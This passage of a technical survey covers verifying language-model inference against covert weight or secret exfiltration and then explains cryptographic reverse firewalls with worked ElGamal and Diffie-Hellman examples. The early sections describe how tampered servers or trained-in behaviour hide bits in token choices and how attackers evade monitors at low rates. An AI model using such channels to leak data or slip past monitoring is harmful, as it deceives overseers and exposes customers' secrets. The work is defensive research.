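To catch theft, a trusted logging system records each prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and runs each prompt and reply through its own copy of the model. A single pass gives the probabilities at every position, and is several times faster than generating the reply. The server then adds the offsets and compares the winning token at each position with the one the customer received. It has to work from the reply as sent, because one different token would change everything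 after it.

If 1% of replies carry a payload, a random check of 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would give stronger guarantees without recomputation, but Rinberg and colleagues note that these proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA-2.

### The choice that rounding errors leave

Recomputation doesn't always give exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on, for example, how many requests they are handling at once.

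These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. If the offset for "starts" in the table were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the total for "starts" would be −0.111, only 0.007 behind "begins", and a rounding error could change the winner. A verifier would then have to accept either word, so a tampered server could send a bit by choosing between them.

About 2% of tokens in Rinberg and colleagues' experiments allowed a choice of this kind. They also sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and arranged the replies in a tree that branches wherever they differ. About 5% of the points in the tree had two continuations, and 0.2% had more than two. With Llama-3.1-8B on a server they controlled, 99.8% of the points had only one continuation.

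Rinberg and colleagues score each token by how plausibly rounding errors could have produced it under the recorded seed. Tokens above a cutoff are *safe*. A token below the cutoff is *suspicious* if it is among the model's most likely choices before the offsets are applied, and *dangerous* otherwise. They added this likelihood check because about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens from one of their Qwen models received the worst possible score.

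They then bound the leak without guessing how an attacker would encode it. If Aₜ is the set of tokens that the verifier would accept as safe at position t, those choices can carry at most

Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

bits in total. A position with one acceptable token contributes nothing, and a position with two contributes one bit. If the verifier also tolerates suspicious tokens from the top eight, each can carry up to three bits. For comparison, a free choice from the whole vocabulary carries about 16 bits.

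Rinberg and colleagues calculated this bound for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using honest replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 real user prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a rank cutoff of eight and less than 0.5% of tokens marked suspicious, the attacker could send less than 0.5% of the information that would otherwise get through. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the result slightly.

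The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻², while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. For 500-token replies, the higher rate would mean up to five false alarms per reply, and the lower rate would mean one in every twenty replies.

Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter bound for an attacker whose accomplice doesn't know the seed. If a fraction p of positions offers a choice among q tokens and the rest offer none, the attacker can send only slightly more than p · log₂ q bits per token. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, that is about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token reply. The proof requires each token's random offsets to depend on the tokens before it, and requires a limit on how many alternative replies the server can try. It also assumes that the positions with a choice occur independently, which an attacker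 might be able to prevent.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a worst-case figure of about 0.1 bits per token for this kind of verification. At that rate, a 500-token reply can carry 50 hidden bits. A thief would need about 160 billion such replies to send a terabyte of weights, but a single reply could hold three four-digit PINs. The rate may therefore be low enough to protect the weights but far too high to protect the firm's customers.

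### What the verifier has to trust

The bound holds only if the verification server and the log can be trusted. The server must run the right code and not leak information itself, and the log must contain every reply exactly as the customer received it. The attacker must also not know in advance which replies the verifier will check, and must have no other channel, such as the timing of the replies.

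The seed also has to come from a trusted source. Otherwise, a tampered server could try one seed after another until an honestly computed reply happened to contain the bits to be leaked. Every token would pass the check, because the server would be choosing the seed instead of the tokens. The biased-ciphertext attack uses the same search, which takes about 2ᵏ attempts for k bits. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a limit on retries that auditors can check, and they advise providers not to let users set seeds.

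Their measurements also come from ordinary conversations. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that an attacker who controls the prompts can reduce the slowdown to a factor of between 60 and 118.

### Combining evidence from many replies

Someone also has to decide when mismatched tokens justify an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. An alarm that sounds at the first mismatch would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful, but a more tolerant one could miss an attacker who deviates so rarely that no single reply looks suspicious.

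Their monitor works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. They first measure how often honest replies contain a mismatch at a position where the two leading tokens were not close, since rounding errors are an unlikely cause there. Let q be a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a stake based on earlier replies. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5 and a clean reply halves it. If honest replies contain a mismatch 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total has no tendency to grow.

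The monitor runs seven of these bets, each with a different definition of "close", and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits an honest server's chance of triggering the alarm to 1 in 200 (0.5%), however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they set q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and the serving software resemble those used for calibration, so an attacker who chooses the prompts could undermine it.

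They tested the monitor on Llama-3.2-3B, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Against an attacker who didn't know the seed and sent an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, it raised the alarm in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and it never raised a false alarm. For comparison, they tried a simple rule that raises the alarm at the first dangerous token, using Rinberg and colleagues' categories with a score cutoff of −5 and a rank cutoff of eight. That rule missed this attacker every time and raised an alarm in every honest run. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left the alarm rule to whoever deploys the system, so the result is evidence against this rule more than against their bound.

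An attacker who knows the seed can make deviations look more like rounding errors. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker within 250 replies in every run at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it didn't catch the attacker within 250 replies in any run at 0.030 bits per token. Those replies contained about 70,000 tokens, so the attacker could have sent about 2,100 bits, enough for about 160 four-digit PINs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates might be too slow for stealing weights but are still fast enough to leak small secrets. Each run resampled the same 250 replies, so the detection rates may not hold for a new deployment.

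### Removing the rounding errors

A better defense would leave the attacker no choice. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a partial version, where the server would settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that exact recomputation is often possible with ordinary software. Results were unpredictable only when parallel calculations added to the same number in the order they finished, which modern software for running models rarely does. Otherwise, a verifier can reproduce every bit by matching the hardware type, weights, software versions, division of work among processors, and number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes while the server is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

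The verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip. In a test on one attention block of the small model Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The program is slow, but it only has to check a random sample. If a server misreports 0.1% of its work, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that these checks would take about 30 server processors a day.

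With exact recomputation, each position has one permitted token, and a reply either passes or fails. This is the closest that inference has come to unique ciphertexts. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and the imitation program doesn't yet cover them. However, several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya ran them repeatedly on real hardware.

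If the tampered server reports the batch size itself, it may be able to choose among batch sizes that lead to different tokens at a near-tie. A trusted component could record the batch size instead, or the firm could use software whose results don't depend on it. An earlier version of such software reduced the server's speed by about 20%, but Cankaya notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report very little slowdown.

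### Payloads that come from the weights

Even exact recomputation can't catch a payload that the model's own weights produce. The verifier runs the same weights on the same prompt with the same seed, so it reproduces the payload and reports a match. Recomputation therefore helps only when the model is trusted and the server may have been tampered with. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scheme offers no defense if revealing the weights is the model's intended behavior.

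Suppose the firm's email model learned in training to write "begins" when the first digit of a customer's PIN is odd and "starts" when it is even. An honest server will reproduce this pattern. A trusted seed doesn't prevent it, because the weights can give the chosen word nearly all of the probability, so the random offsets will rarely change the result. The lists of numbers in which Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues found traces of PINs would also pass, since nobody had tampered with the model or the software that ran it.

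The theorem about unique ciphertexts has the same limit. Unique ciphertexts remove the program's choice of how to encrypt a message, but the theorem takes the message as given, because the user wrote it. A language model writes the message itself, and no standard defines exactly which email it should write.

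## What a cryptographic reverse firewall is

Unique ciphertexts protect users by leaving a tampered program nothing to choose. Public-key encryption can't use them because anyone can encrypt with Bob's published key. If "yes" had only one ciphertext, an eavesdropper could compute it and compare it with the one sent to Bob. The sender therefore has to use random numbers, which a tampered program can misuse.

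*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) proposes placing a second machine, the reverse firewall, between Alice's computer and the network. The program on Alice's computer chooses its random numbers, and the reverse firewall changes them. Unlike an ordinary firewall, which protects a computer from the outside world, a reverse firewall protects Alice from her own computer.

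### The definition

A protocol begins with a setup step that gives each party a private starting state σ and sets the public parameters and the order of messages. Each party P consists of three algorithms: next(σ) produces its next message, receive(σ, m) updates its state when a message m arrives, and output(σ) returns its final result.

A reverse firewall W is a stateful algorithm. It takes its own state and a message, and returns an updated state and a message, which may be different. Placing W in front of P gives a composed party, written W ∘ P, with the algorithms

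next′(σ) = W(next(σ)),

receive′(σ, m) = receive(σ, W(m)),

output′(σ) = output(σ).

The firewall W can change every message that Alice sends or receives. It starts with only the public parameters and has no access to her private state, inputs or keys. It can't change the result that her program reports to her.

A commitment scheme is the digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice commits to a value v, such as a bid in an auction, by sending Com(v, r), where r is a random number. Later she opens the commitment by sending v and r, and Bob checks that they match it. The scheme is *hiding* if Bob learns nothing about v before the opening, and *binding* if Alice can't open the commitment to a different value.

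A tampered program can leak information through its choice of r. Arnold, Berndt and colleagues (2025), in *Protection Against Subversion Corruptions via Reverse Firewalls*, describe a firewall for commitments that anyone can add together, so that

Com(v, r) + Com(0, r′) = Com(v, r + r′).

The firewall draws r′ at random and adds Com(0, r′). The bid stays the same, but because the addition wraps around, as on a clock, r + r′ is uniformly random whatever the program chose for r. The firewall keeps r′ as its state because it later has to change the opening from (v, r) to (v, r + r′).

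### Three properties

Every protocol has functionality requirements F, for example that Bob ends up with Alice's bid, and security requirements S, for example hiding. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz consider only protocols that meet both without a firewall. They define three properties that a firewall may have.

A firewall *maintains functionality* if, except with negligible probability, the protocol still meets F when Alice's honest program runs behind it. This property concerns only the honest program, so it has no strong and weak forms.

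A firewall *strongly preserves security* if the protocol still meets S no matter which efficient program replaces Alice's. It *weakly preserves security* if this holds for every efficient replacement that maintains functionality, meaning that it still satisfies F, however else it deviates from the protocol.

The strong form is demanding. In a coin toss over a network, for example, ordinary security means that a cheating Bob can't bias the result. If Bob has also tampered with Alice's computer, his program and hers both work to bias the result in his favor, and only the firewall can prevent this.

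A firewall *resists exfiltration* if an observer can't tell whether the program behind it is tampered or honest. This property also has a strong form, which covers every efficient tampered program, and a weak form, which covers only those that maintain functionality. A firewall is *robust* if it maintains functionality and has the other two properties in their strong form. Its resistance to exfiltration must also hold even if the adversary controls every party except Alice.

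### The LEAK game

The precise definition of exfiltration resistance is a game called LEAK.

1. The adversary writes a tampered program for Alice and chooses the inputs of all parties. If it also controls other parties, such as Bob, it writes a program for them too.
2. A hidden coin flip decides whether Alice runs the tampered program or the honest one. In both cases she runs it behind the firewall.
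3. The parties carry out the protocol.
4. The adversary receives all the messages that passed between the parties, along with the final state of the parties it controls.
5. The adversary guesses which program Alice ran, and wins if the guess is right.

The firewall is strongly exfiltration-resistant if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than guessing. Weak exfiltration resistance requires this only for adversaries whose program for Alice maintains functionality.

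Suppose the tampered program sends 20 ciphertexts and chooses its random numbers so that the adversary's keyed function labels all of them 0, as in the biased-ciphertext attack. Without a firewall, the adversary guesses "tampered" whenever it sees 20 zeros. An honest program produces 20 zeros about once in a million runs, so the adversary's advantage is about 0.999999. If a firewall re-randomizes every ciphertext, each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the program is tampered or honest, and the advantage drops to practically zero.

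The adversary only has to recognize the tampered program to win, but the game also tests whether secrets can be stolen. If some program could get a PIN past the firewall, the adversary could put a random PIN into that program and check whether it arrived. With the honest program running, the decoded number would match only once in 10,000 games, so the adversary would nearly always guess correctly which program was running.

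Because Alice is behind the firewall in both cases, the firewall is allowed to leave visible traces of its own. For example, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz didn't want to rule out a firewall that signs every message. Their own firewalls are *transparent*, which means an honest program behaves identically with and without them.

The guarantee applies only to observers with limited computing power. The game also doesn't model when messages arrive. A real firewall would have to deal with timing separately, for instance by always waiting the same time before forwarding Alice's reply.

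### Preserving security without stopping leaks

The commitment firewall strongly preserves hiding, since Bob learns nothing about the committed value before the opening, whatever the tampered program does. But the program can ignore Alice's bid, commit to her PIN instead and then open the commitment as usual, so that Bob reads 4821. Hiding covers only the time before the opening, so this doesn't violate it, but an adversary who controls Bob easily wins the LEAK game. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that no firewall can strongly prevent this, because an opening is meant to reveal a value to Bob.

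Binding has even less to do with secrecy, so a firewall can preserve it and still let any amount of information out. *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* (Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2016) gives another example. A designer could add an arbitrary message to the start of any protocol for agreeing on a secret key. The key would be as secure as before, but a tampered program could put any information in the extra message.

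For encryption, a firewall keeps an eavesdropper from learning anything about the plaintext if and only if it resists exfiltration to that eavesdropper. In general, though, resisting exfiltration doesn't guarantee security either. The LEAK game covers only efficient adversaries, so a firewall can pass it and still fail a security requirement that must hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power.

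Some designers no longer try to prevent all exfiltration and aim only for security. For example, the firewalls in *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World* (Duverger, Fouque and colleagues, 2026) restore a particular property that the protocol lost through tampering, such as the security of the key.

### Tampering that keeps the protocol working

Dodis and colleagues argue that real attackers usually keep the protocol working, which makes weak guarantees useful. They say that all the real-world compromises they cite maintain functionality, as do algorithm-substitution attacks. The program that committed to a PIN doesn't maintain functionality, because Bob never received Alice's bid.

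This restriction also allows a firewall to protect Alice against Bob, the recipient of her messages. A program that maintains functionality must deliver her message to him, but a weakly exfiltration-resistant firewall prevents it from sending him anything else. Dodis and colleagues describe such firewalls as preventing steganography.

The restriction also excludes what they call an "attack by refusal". In their example, a tampered program sends nothing if the first bit of Alice's bank account number is zero and behaves normally otherwise. To hide this bit, the firewall would have to invent a convincing message on Alice's behalf, which it can't do if the message needs her signature.

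A program can maintain functionality and still misbehave on rare occasions. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz illustrate this with *oblivious transfer*, in which Alice holds two messages and Bob receives one of his choice, without Alice learning which one or Bob learning anything about the other. Bob's first message is a random value from a very large set. A tampered version of Alice's program could respond to one particular value by sending the XOR (the bit-by-bit difference) of her two messages. An honest Bob will almost never send that value, so the program counts as maintaining functionality, but a dishonest Bob can send it deliberately. They add a second firewall that randomizes Bob's messages before they reach Alice, so the trigger doesn't get through.

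Chakraborty, Magri and colleagues (2022) use a stricter condition in *Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Cryptography*. They call tampering *specious* if no efficient test that merely runs the program can tell the tampered version from the honest one. A program that always used the same "random" number would fail this condition but could still maintain functionality. Specious programs can still leak information. Suppose the honest program outputs random numbers, and the tampered one outputs encrypted values of a counter, which look random to anyone without the key. An attacker who has the key decrypts two of them, finds 5310 and 5311, and knows that the tampered program is running.

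### What happens if the firewall is corrupt

Installing a firewall gives attackers one more machine to attack. Dodis and colleagues respond that the protocol must already be secure without a firewall. If Alice's program is honest, a corrupt firewall is therefore no worse than any other hostile machine on the network. In this sense, Alice trusts the firewall no more than she trusts the network.

| Alice's program | Firewall | What protects her secrets |
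|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | The protocol |
| Honest | Corrupt | The protocol, if it withstands a network that alters messages |
| Tampered | Honest | The firewall, within its guarantees |
| Tampered | Corrupt | Nothing |

The condition in the second row is hard to meet. Many key-agreement protocols detect interference by having both sides sign a record of the messages, and this check would also reject an honest firewall's changes. Even a protocol that meets the condition can't stop a corrupt firewall from blocking Alice's communication.

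In the third row, Alice depends completely on the firewall, and its random numbers must stay secret. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a firewall that follows its instructions but lets the attacker look inside. This is harmless if Alice's program is honest, since the firewall holds none of her secrets. If her program has been tampered with, they treat her as fully corrupt. In the commitment example, an attacker who learns r′ can subtract Com(0, r′) and recover exactly what the tampered program sent.

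In Chakraborty and colleagues' protocols, Alice's program also receives information about some of the firewall's changes, so it has to account for the firewall. Arnold and colleagues object that this gives up too much security when the firewall is corrupt, because the model then normally treats an honest Alice as malicious too. In their own model, neither Alice's program nor Bob's has to account for the firewall, and a corrupt firewall can do no more than impersonate Alice. For commitments, they prevent this impersonation by adding *unique signatures*, which allow only one valid signature per message. With ordinary signatures, a tampered program could use its choice of signature as another covert channel.

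Alice can also use more than one firewall. Her employer might have its own, one from a security contractor and one that came with its network equipment. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz therefore require firewalls to be *stackable*, meaning that Alice's honest program still works behind any reasonable number of copies. If a firewall degraded each message slightly, the program might work behind one copy but fail behind ten.

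When firewalls are stacked, only one needs to be honest. If only the middle one of three is honest, the inner firewall and Alice's program together count as one tampered program, and the outer firewall counts as part of the hostile network. If the honest firewall has only weak guarantees, the inner firewall and the program must together maintain functionality.

### Related models

Reverse firewalls are closely related to the wardens in the prisoners' problem. Cryptographers in the 1980s and 1990s looked for *subliminal-free* channels, which carry no hidden messages, and for *divertible* protocols, which a warden can re-randomize. *Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography* (Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss, 1998) requires that honest parties not notice the warden, and that two cheating parties be unable to tell whether they are talking to each other through the warden or each to an honest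 partner. Blaze and colleagues already observed that a second and third warden could join the first. But their warden serves both sides and sees both messages of a round before changing either. Their key-exchange example depends on this, because if Bob can wait for Alice's message, a tampered Bob can try replies until the shared key starts with a zero.

*Collusion-free* protocols are meant to stop participants, such as bidders in an auction, from using a protocol's random numbers to coordinate their actions. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) presented protocols that don't themselves give players a way to do this, though players could still signal by winking or coughing. The method relied on physical envelopes and left each player only one acceptable message at every step. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) replaced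 the envelopes with a mediator that re-randomizes all messages. If the mediator is corrupt, the players can collude, but the protocol still provides the usual privacy and correctness. Unlike a reverse firewall, the mediator handles every party's messages, and the protocol can't run without it.

A *combiner* merges several implementations of the same cryptographic tool into one that is secure if enough of them are. For example, Alice could generate a key with each implementation and XOR the keys, so an attacker would need to know all of them. This helps against bugs and false mathematical assumptions. But Alice needs at least one sound implementation and a sound combiner, whereas a robust firewall protects her even if nothing on her computer is sound.

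A *watchdog* tests a program instead of changing its messages. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) developed this model, in which the attacker supplies the parts of a program and the watchdog compares them with the official specification. In later versions, a small trusted step assembles the parts. An *offline* watchdog tests only once, before anyone uses the program, so it can't catch a program that follows the specification until testing ends. An *online* watchdog also monitors the public messages, and an *omniscient* watchdog sees the secret keys too.

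Testing tends to miss rare flaws as well as secret triggers. In *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs*, Bemmann, Chen and Jager (2021) address this by XORing many keys, say 128, each made with separate random numbers. If at least half of the random numbers trigger the flaw, 128 tests will almost certainly find it. If fewer do, at least one of the 128 keys is almost certainly sound, which is enough to make the combined key secure.

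*Access control encryption* uses the word "sanitizer" in a narrower sense, for a server that enforces who may send to whom. A company might use it to stop a researcher with top-secret clearance from sending anything to an intern. The server doesn't learn the message, the sender or even the policy. In a simple version with one permitted sender, the sender and the server share a secret number, say 7. The sender encrypts this number along with the message. The server picks a random s and computes, without decrypting anything, an encryption of

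(sender's number − 7) · s + message.

For the permitted sender, the first term is zero, so the message arrives. If a sender guesses 5, the recipient gets the message minus 2s, which they can't distinguish from a random number. The server therefore needs a secret key, and it destroys a forbidden message entirely. A reverse firewall has no secret key, and it delivers Alice's message while trying to remove only what a tampered program has added.

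## How reverse firewalls are built

The commitment firewall adds its own random number to the one that Alice's program chose, so the program's choice stops mattering. The same approach works for encryption if someone without the decryption key can change the random part of a ciphertext. ElGamal encryption, which dates from 1985, allows this, and many reverse firewalls build on it.

### Re-randomizing a ciphertext

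ElGamal works in a *group*, which for this purpose is a set of numbers whose products stay in the set. A toy example is the powers of g = 2 modulo 23, which are the remainders after dividing each power by 23. They are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat. The group has 11 elements, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

Bob picks the secret key x = 3 and publishes h = gˣ = 8. To send him the message m = 9, Alice's program picks a random exponent r and sends

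(u, v) = (gʳ, hʳ · m).

With r = 4, the first number is 2⁴ = 16. The second is 8⁴ · 9 = 2 · 9 = 18, because 8⁴ leaves a remainder of 2. Bob raises 16 to the power of his secret key, which also gives 2, and divides 18 by 2 to get 9.

Alice's firewall picks its own exponent r′ and replaces the ciphertext with

(gʳ′ · u, hʳ′ · v).

With r′ = 5, the multipliers are 2⁵ = 9 and 8⁵ = 16. The new ciphertext is (9 · 16, 16 · 18) = (6, 12). Bob computes 6³ = 9 and divides 12 by 9, which gives 9 again, since 9 · 9 = 81 leaves a remainder of 12. The firewall needed only Bob's public key, and the calculation revealed neither the message nor the secret key to it.

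An honest program that picked the exponent 4 + 5 = 9 would have produced (6, 12). Suppose a tampered program signals a 0 by choosing r = 4 and a 1 by choosing r = 7. The table shows the first number of the ciphertext that leaves the firewall.

| Firewall's exponent r′ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program chose 4 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
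| Program chose 7 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 |

Each row contains every element of the group exactly once. If the firewall picks r′ uniformly, seeing a 6 doesn't help an observer tell which row it came from. This holds however the program chooses r, including by the secret labels in the biased-ciphertext attack. But if the firewall picked r′ only from 0 and 1, the first row would give 16 or 9 and the second 13 or 3, so an observer could tell the rows apart and recover the payload.

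Bob can decrypt the message but learns nothing else, because the message and the first number together determine the second. An eavesdropper shouldn't learn even the message. This relies on the *decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption* that no efficient algorithm, given only g, gˣ and gʸ, can tell gˣʸ from a random group element. The assumption is false in a group of 11 elements, where anyone can list all the powers, but plausible in suitable groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements.

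The firewall also has to check that it received group elements. The pair (5, 21) decrypts to 9 as well, but 5 is not a power of 2 modulo 23. Multiplying it by powers of 2 never brings it into the group, and an observer can detect this by raising the first number to the 11th power, which gives 1 for members of the group and 22 for other numbers. A tampered program could therefore send one bit per ciphertext past a firewall that skips this check. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's general-purpose construction prevents this by replacing any malformed ciphertext with two random group elements.

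If Bob's computer is the tampered one, it could publish a key whose secret half the attacker already knows. Dodis and colleagues therefore give Bob a firewall that changes his public key on its way out. The firewall picks random α and β and replaces (g, h) with (g^α, h^β). With α = 3 and β = 5, the pair (2, 8) becomes (8, 16). Alice encrypts 9 under the new key with r = 4 and sends (2, 12). The firewall raises the first number to the power β/α, which is 9 modulo 11, and passes (6, 12) to Bob, who can decrypt it with his old secret key, 3. An attacker who planted that key can't decrypt what Alice sent without knowing α and β.

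### Long messages and bad keys

Each ElGamal encryption holds only one group element. If an element holds 32 bytes, a one-megabyte attachment needs more than 31,000 encryptions, and the firewall has to redo them all. Ordinary software avoids this work with *hybrid encryption*. Alice's program picks a random session key, encrypts only that key with Bob's public key, and encrypts the message with the session key using a much faster method.

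A firewall can re-randomize the encrypted session key, but this doesn't help if the session key itself is bad. A tampered program can use a fixed key that the attacker knows. Bob still receives the right message, so the program maintains functionality, but the attacker can read it too. The program could also try different session keys until the encrypted message takes a form that leaks information.

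To repair this, the firewall would have to change the session key in both parts of the ciphertext. That would require a fast encryption method that lets an outsider convert an encryption under one key into an encryption of the same message under another. Dodis and colleagues show that any such method could be used to build public-key encryption.

Dodis and colleagues conclude that the supposedly fast method can't be any faster than public-key encryption, because it could itself be used as public-key encryption. Bob would encrypt a random message under a secret key and publish the ciphertext as his public key. To send a 0, Alice would pick a random change of key, apply it to Bob's ciphertext, and send the result with a true description of the change. To send a 1, she would describe a different change from the one she made. Only Bob could check whether the description is true, because he knows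 the original key.

### Agreeing on a key

Alice and Bob can instead choose the session key together, so the messages that determine it pass through the firewall. In *Diffie-Hellman key agreement*, Alice picks a secret a and sends A = gᵃ, and Bob picks a secret b and sends B = gᵇ. Alice then computes Bᵃ and Bob computes Aᵇ. Both results equal gᵃᵇ, which becomes the key.

Alice's firewall raises both messages to the same random power α. In the toy group, suppose a = 3, b = 6 and α = 5. Alice sends 8, which the firewall changes to 8⁵ = 16, and Bob computes 16⁶ = 4. Bob sends 18, which the firewall changes to 18⁵ = 3, and Alice computes 3³ = 4. They agree on the key 4, although neither received what the other sent. Bob receives a random group element whatever value Alice's program picked for a.

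This doesn't protect Bob if his own program has been tampered with. His program sends the last message, and it chooses b after receiving the number from Alice. It can therefore try different values of b until one gives a key with the bits an attacker wants, and only then send its reply. Fixing the first ten bits of the key takes about a thousand attempts. Bob's firewall can't prevent this, because an honest Bob must end up with the same key as Alice, and his key depends only on b and the number he received. Dodis and colleagues point out that the problem affects any protocol in which someone learns the key while sending a message that influences it.

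Their repair makes Bob commit to B before he sees anything from Alice. Bob sends a commitment, Alice sends A, and Bob opens the commitment. The firewall has to turn a commitment to B into a commitment to B^α without knowing B, which rules out most commitment schemes. Dodis and colleagues use a variant of one by Torben Pedersen. With a second public group element f and random exponents r and s, the commitment to B is

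Com(B) = (gʳ · fˢ, fˢ · B).

The firewall raises both numbers to the power α, which gives a commitment to B^α with the exponents αr and αs. It then multiplies the first number by gʳ′ · fˢ′ and the second by fˢ′, which makes the exponents random again. When Bob later reveals r and s, the firewall passes on αr + r′ and αs + s′. Even an attacker who planted Bob's b in advance can't compute the key, because the final key also depends on α.

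The repair adds one message to plain Diffie-Hellman. It works for Bob only if his program eventually opens the commitment, because a program that refused to open it for certain keys could still influence which keys the two parties end up using.

Once Alice and Bob share a key, Alice encrypts her message with a method that allows only one valid ciphertext per message under that key, and her firewall lets the result through unchanged. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A tampered program can ignore the shared key and encrypt with one the attacker knows, although Bob would then fail to decrypt the message. If the program can choose the message after it learns the key, it can also encrypt many candidates and send one whose ciphertext starts with, for example, a run of zeros. The firewall can't change that ciphertext because no other is valid for the same message.

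### Signing a key that the firewall has changed

So far an attacker could still impersonate Bob. The usual protection, signing a record of the messages, fails because the firewall has changed them. Alice and Bob instead need to sign a value that identifies the key, is the same for both of them despite the firewall's changes, and can be computed by the firewall so it can check the signatures. They can't sign the key itself because the firewall isn't supposed to know it.

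Dodis and colleagues found a suitable value with a *bilinear map*, a function e that takes two group elements and satisfies

e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ.

Anyone who sees A and B can compute e(A, B), but this doesn't reveal gᵃᵇ. The full protocol has four messages. In this version Alice makes the commitment, and her firewall again picks a random α.

| Message | What the sender sends | What the firewall passes on |
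|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to Bob | Commitment to A | Re-randomized commitment to A^α |
| 2. Bob to Alice | B | B^α |
| 3. Alice to Bob | Opening, and signature on e(A, B^α) | Adjusted opening, same signature |
| 4. Bob to Alice | Signature on e(A^α, B) | Same signature |

The two signed values are equal because both are e(g, g) raised to the power abα. Each signature also covers a number that identifies the session, so an attacker can't reuse the signature in another session. The firewall checks both signatures and stops the protocol if either is invalid.

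The bilinear map also lets anyone test whether a given number is gᵃᵇ, so gᵃᵇ no longer looks random, even though it is still hard to compute. Alice and Bob therefore apply a cryptographic hash function to it and use the output as their key.

The firewall can change every part of this exchange except the signatures, because it has no signing key. Dodis and colleagues therefore use unique signatures. Each message has only one valid signature, so a tampered program can't hide data in its choice of signature. They also mention *re-randomizable* signatures, which the firewall can turn into other valid signatures, as an alternative.

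Many real systems use signatures that are neither unique nor re-randomizable. One example is ECDSA, a common standard used by the small hardware tokens that people use as a second login step. A tampered token could hide its secrets in ordinary-looking login messages. *True2F* (2018) presents what is essentially a reverse firewall for these tokens, with a special signing protocol for ECDSA. So a firewall can sometimes be built for a signature scheme that doesn't suit one, but the designer may have to create a new protocol.

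Dodis and colleagues' four-message protocol needs a small, fixed number of public-key operations, however long Alice's message is. They considered it efficient enough for practical use and left the implementation to others.

### Oblivious transfer and private computation

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz had already built firewalls for a more demanding task, oblivious transfer. Alice's two messages are m₀ and m₁, and Bob's secret choice between them is a bit b. He picks a random group element c and a random exponent y, and sends g and c along with

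d = gʸ and k = cʸ · gᵇ.

For each message mᵢ, Alice picks random exponents r and s and returns

uᵢ = gʳ · cˢ and vᵢ = dʳ · (k/gⁱ)ˢ · mᵢ.

For the message Bob chose, k/gⁱ equals cʸ, so vᵢ is uᵢʸ · mᵢ and he can divide out uᵢʸ. For the other message, an extra factor of gˢ or g⁻ˢ remains. For every possible s, some r gives the same uᵢ, so Bob can't work out s from uᵢ, and the extra factor hides the message completely.

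Alice's firewall re-randomizes her reply much as it would an ElGamal ciphertext, with fresh r and s for each message. Bob's firewall has to give him a new c and a new y while leaving b alone, even though it doesn't know b. If c = gˣ, then k is g raised to the power xy + b. The firewall picks x′ and y′ and wants the exponent (x + x′)(y + y′) + b. Multiplying this out gives

(xy + b) + xy′ + x′y + x′y′,

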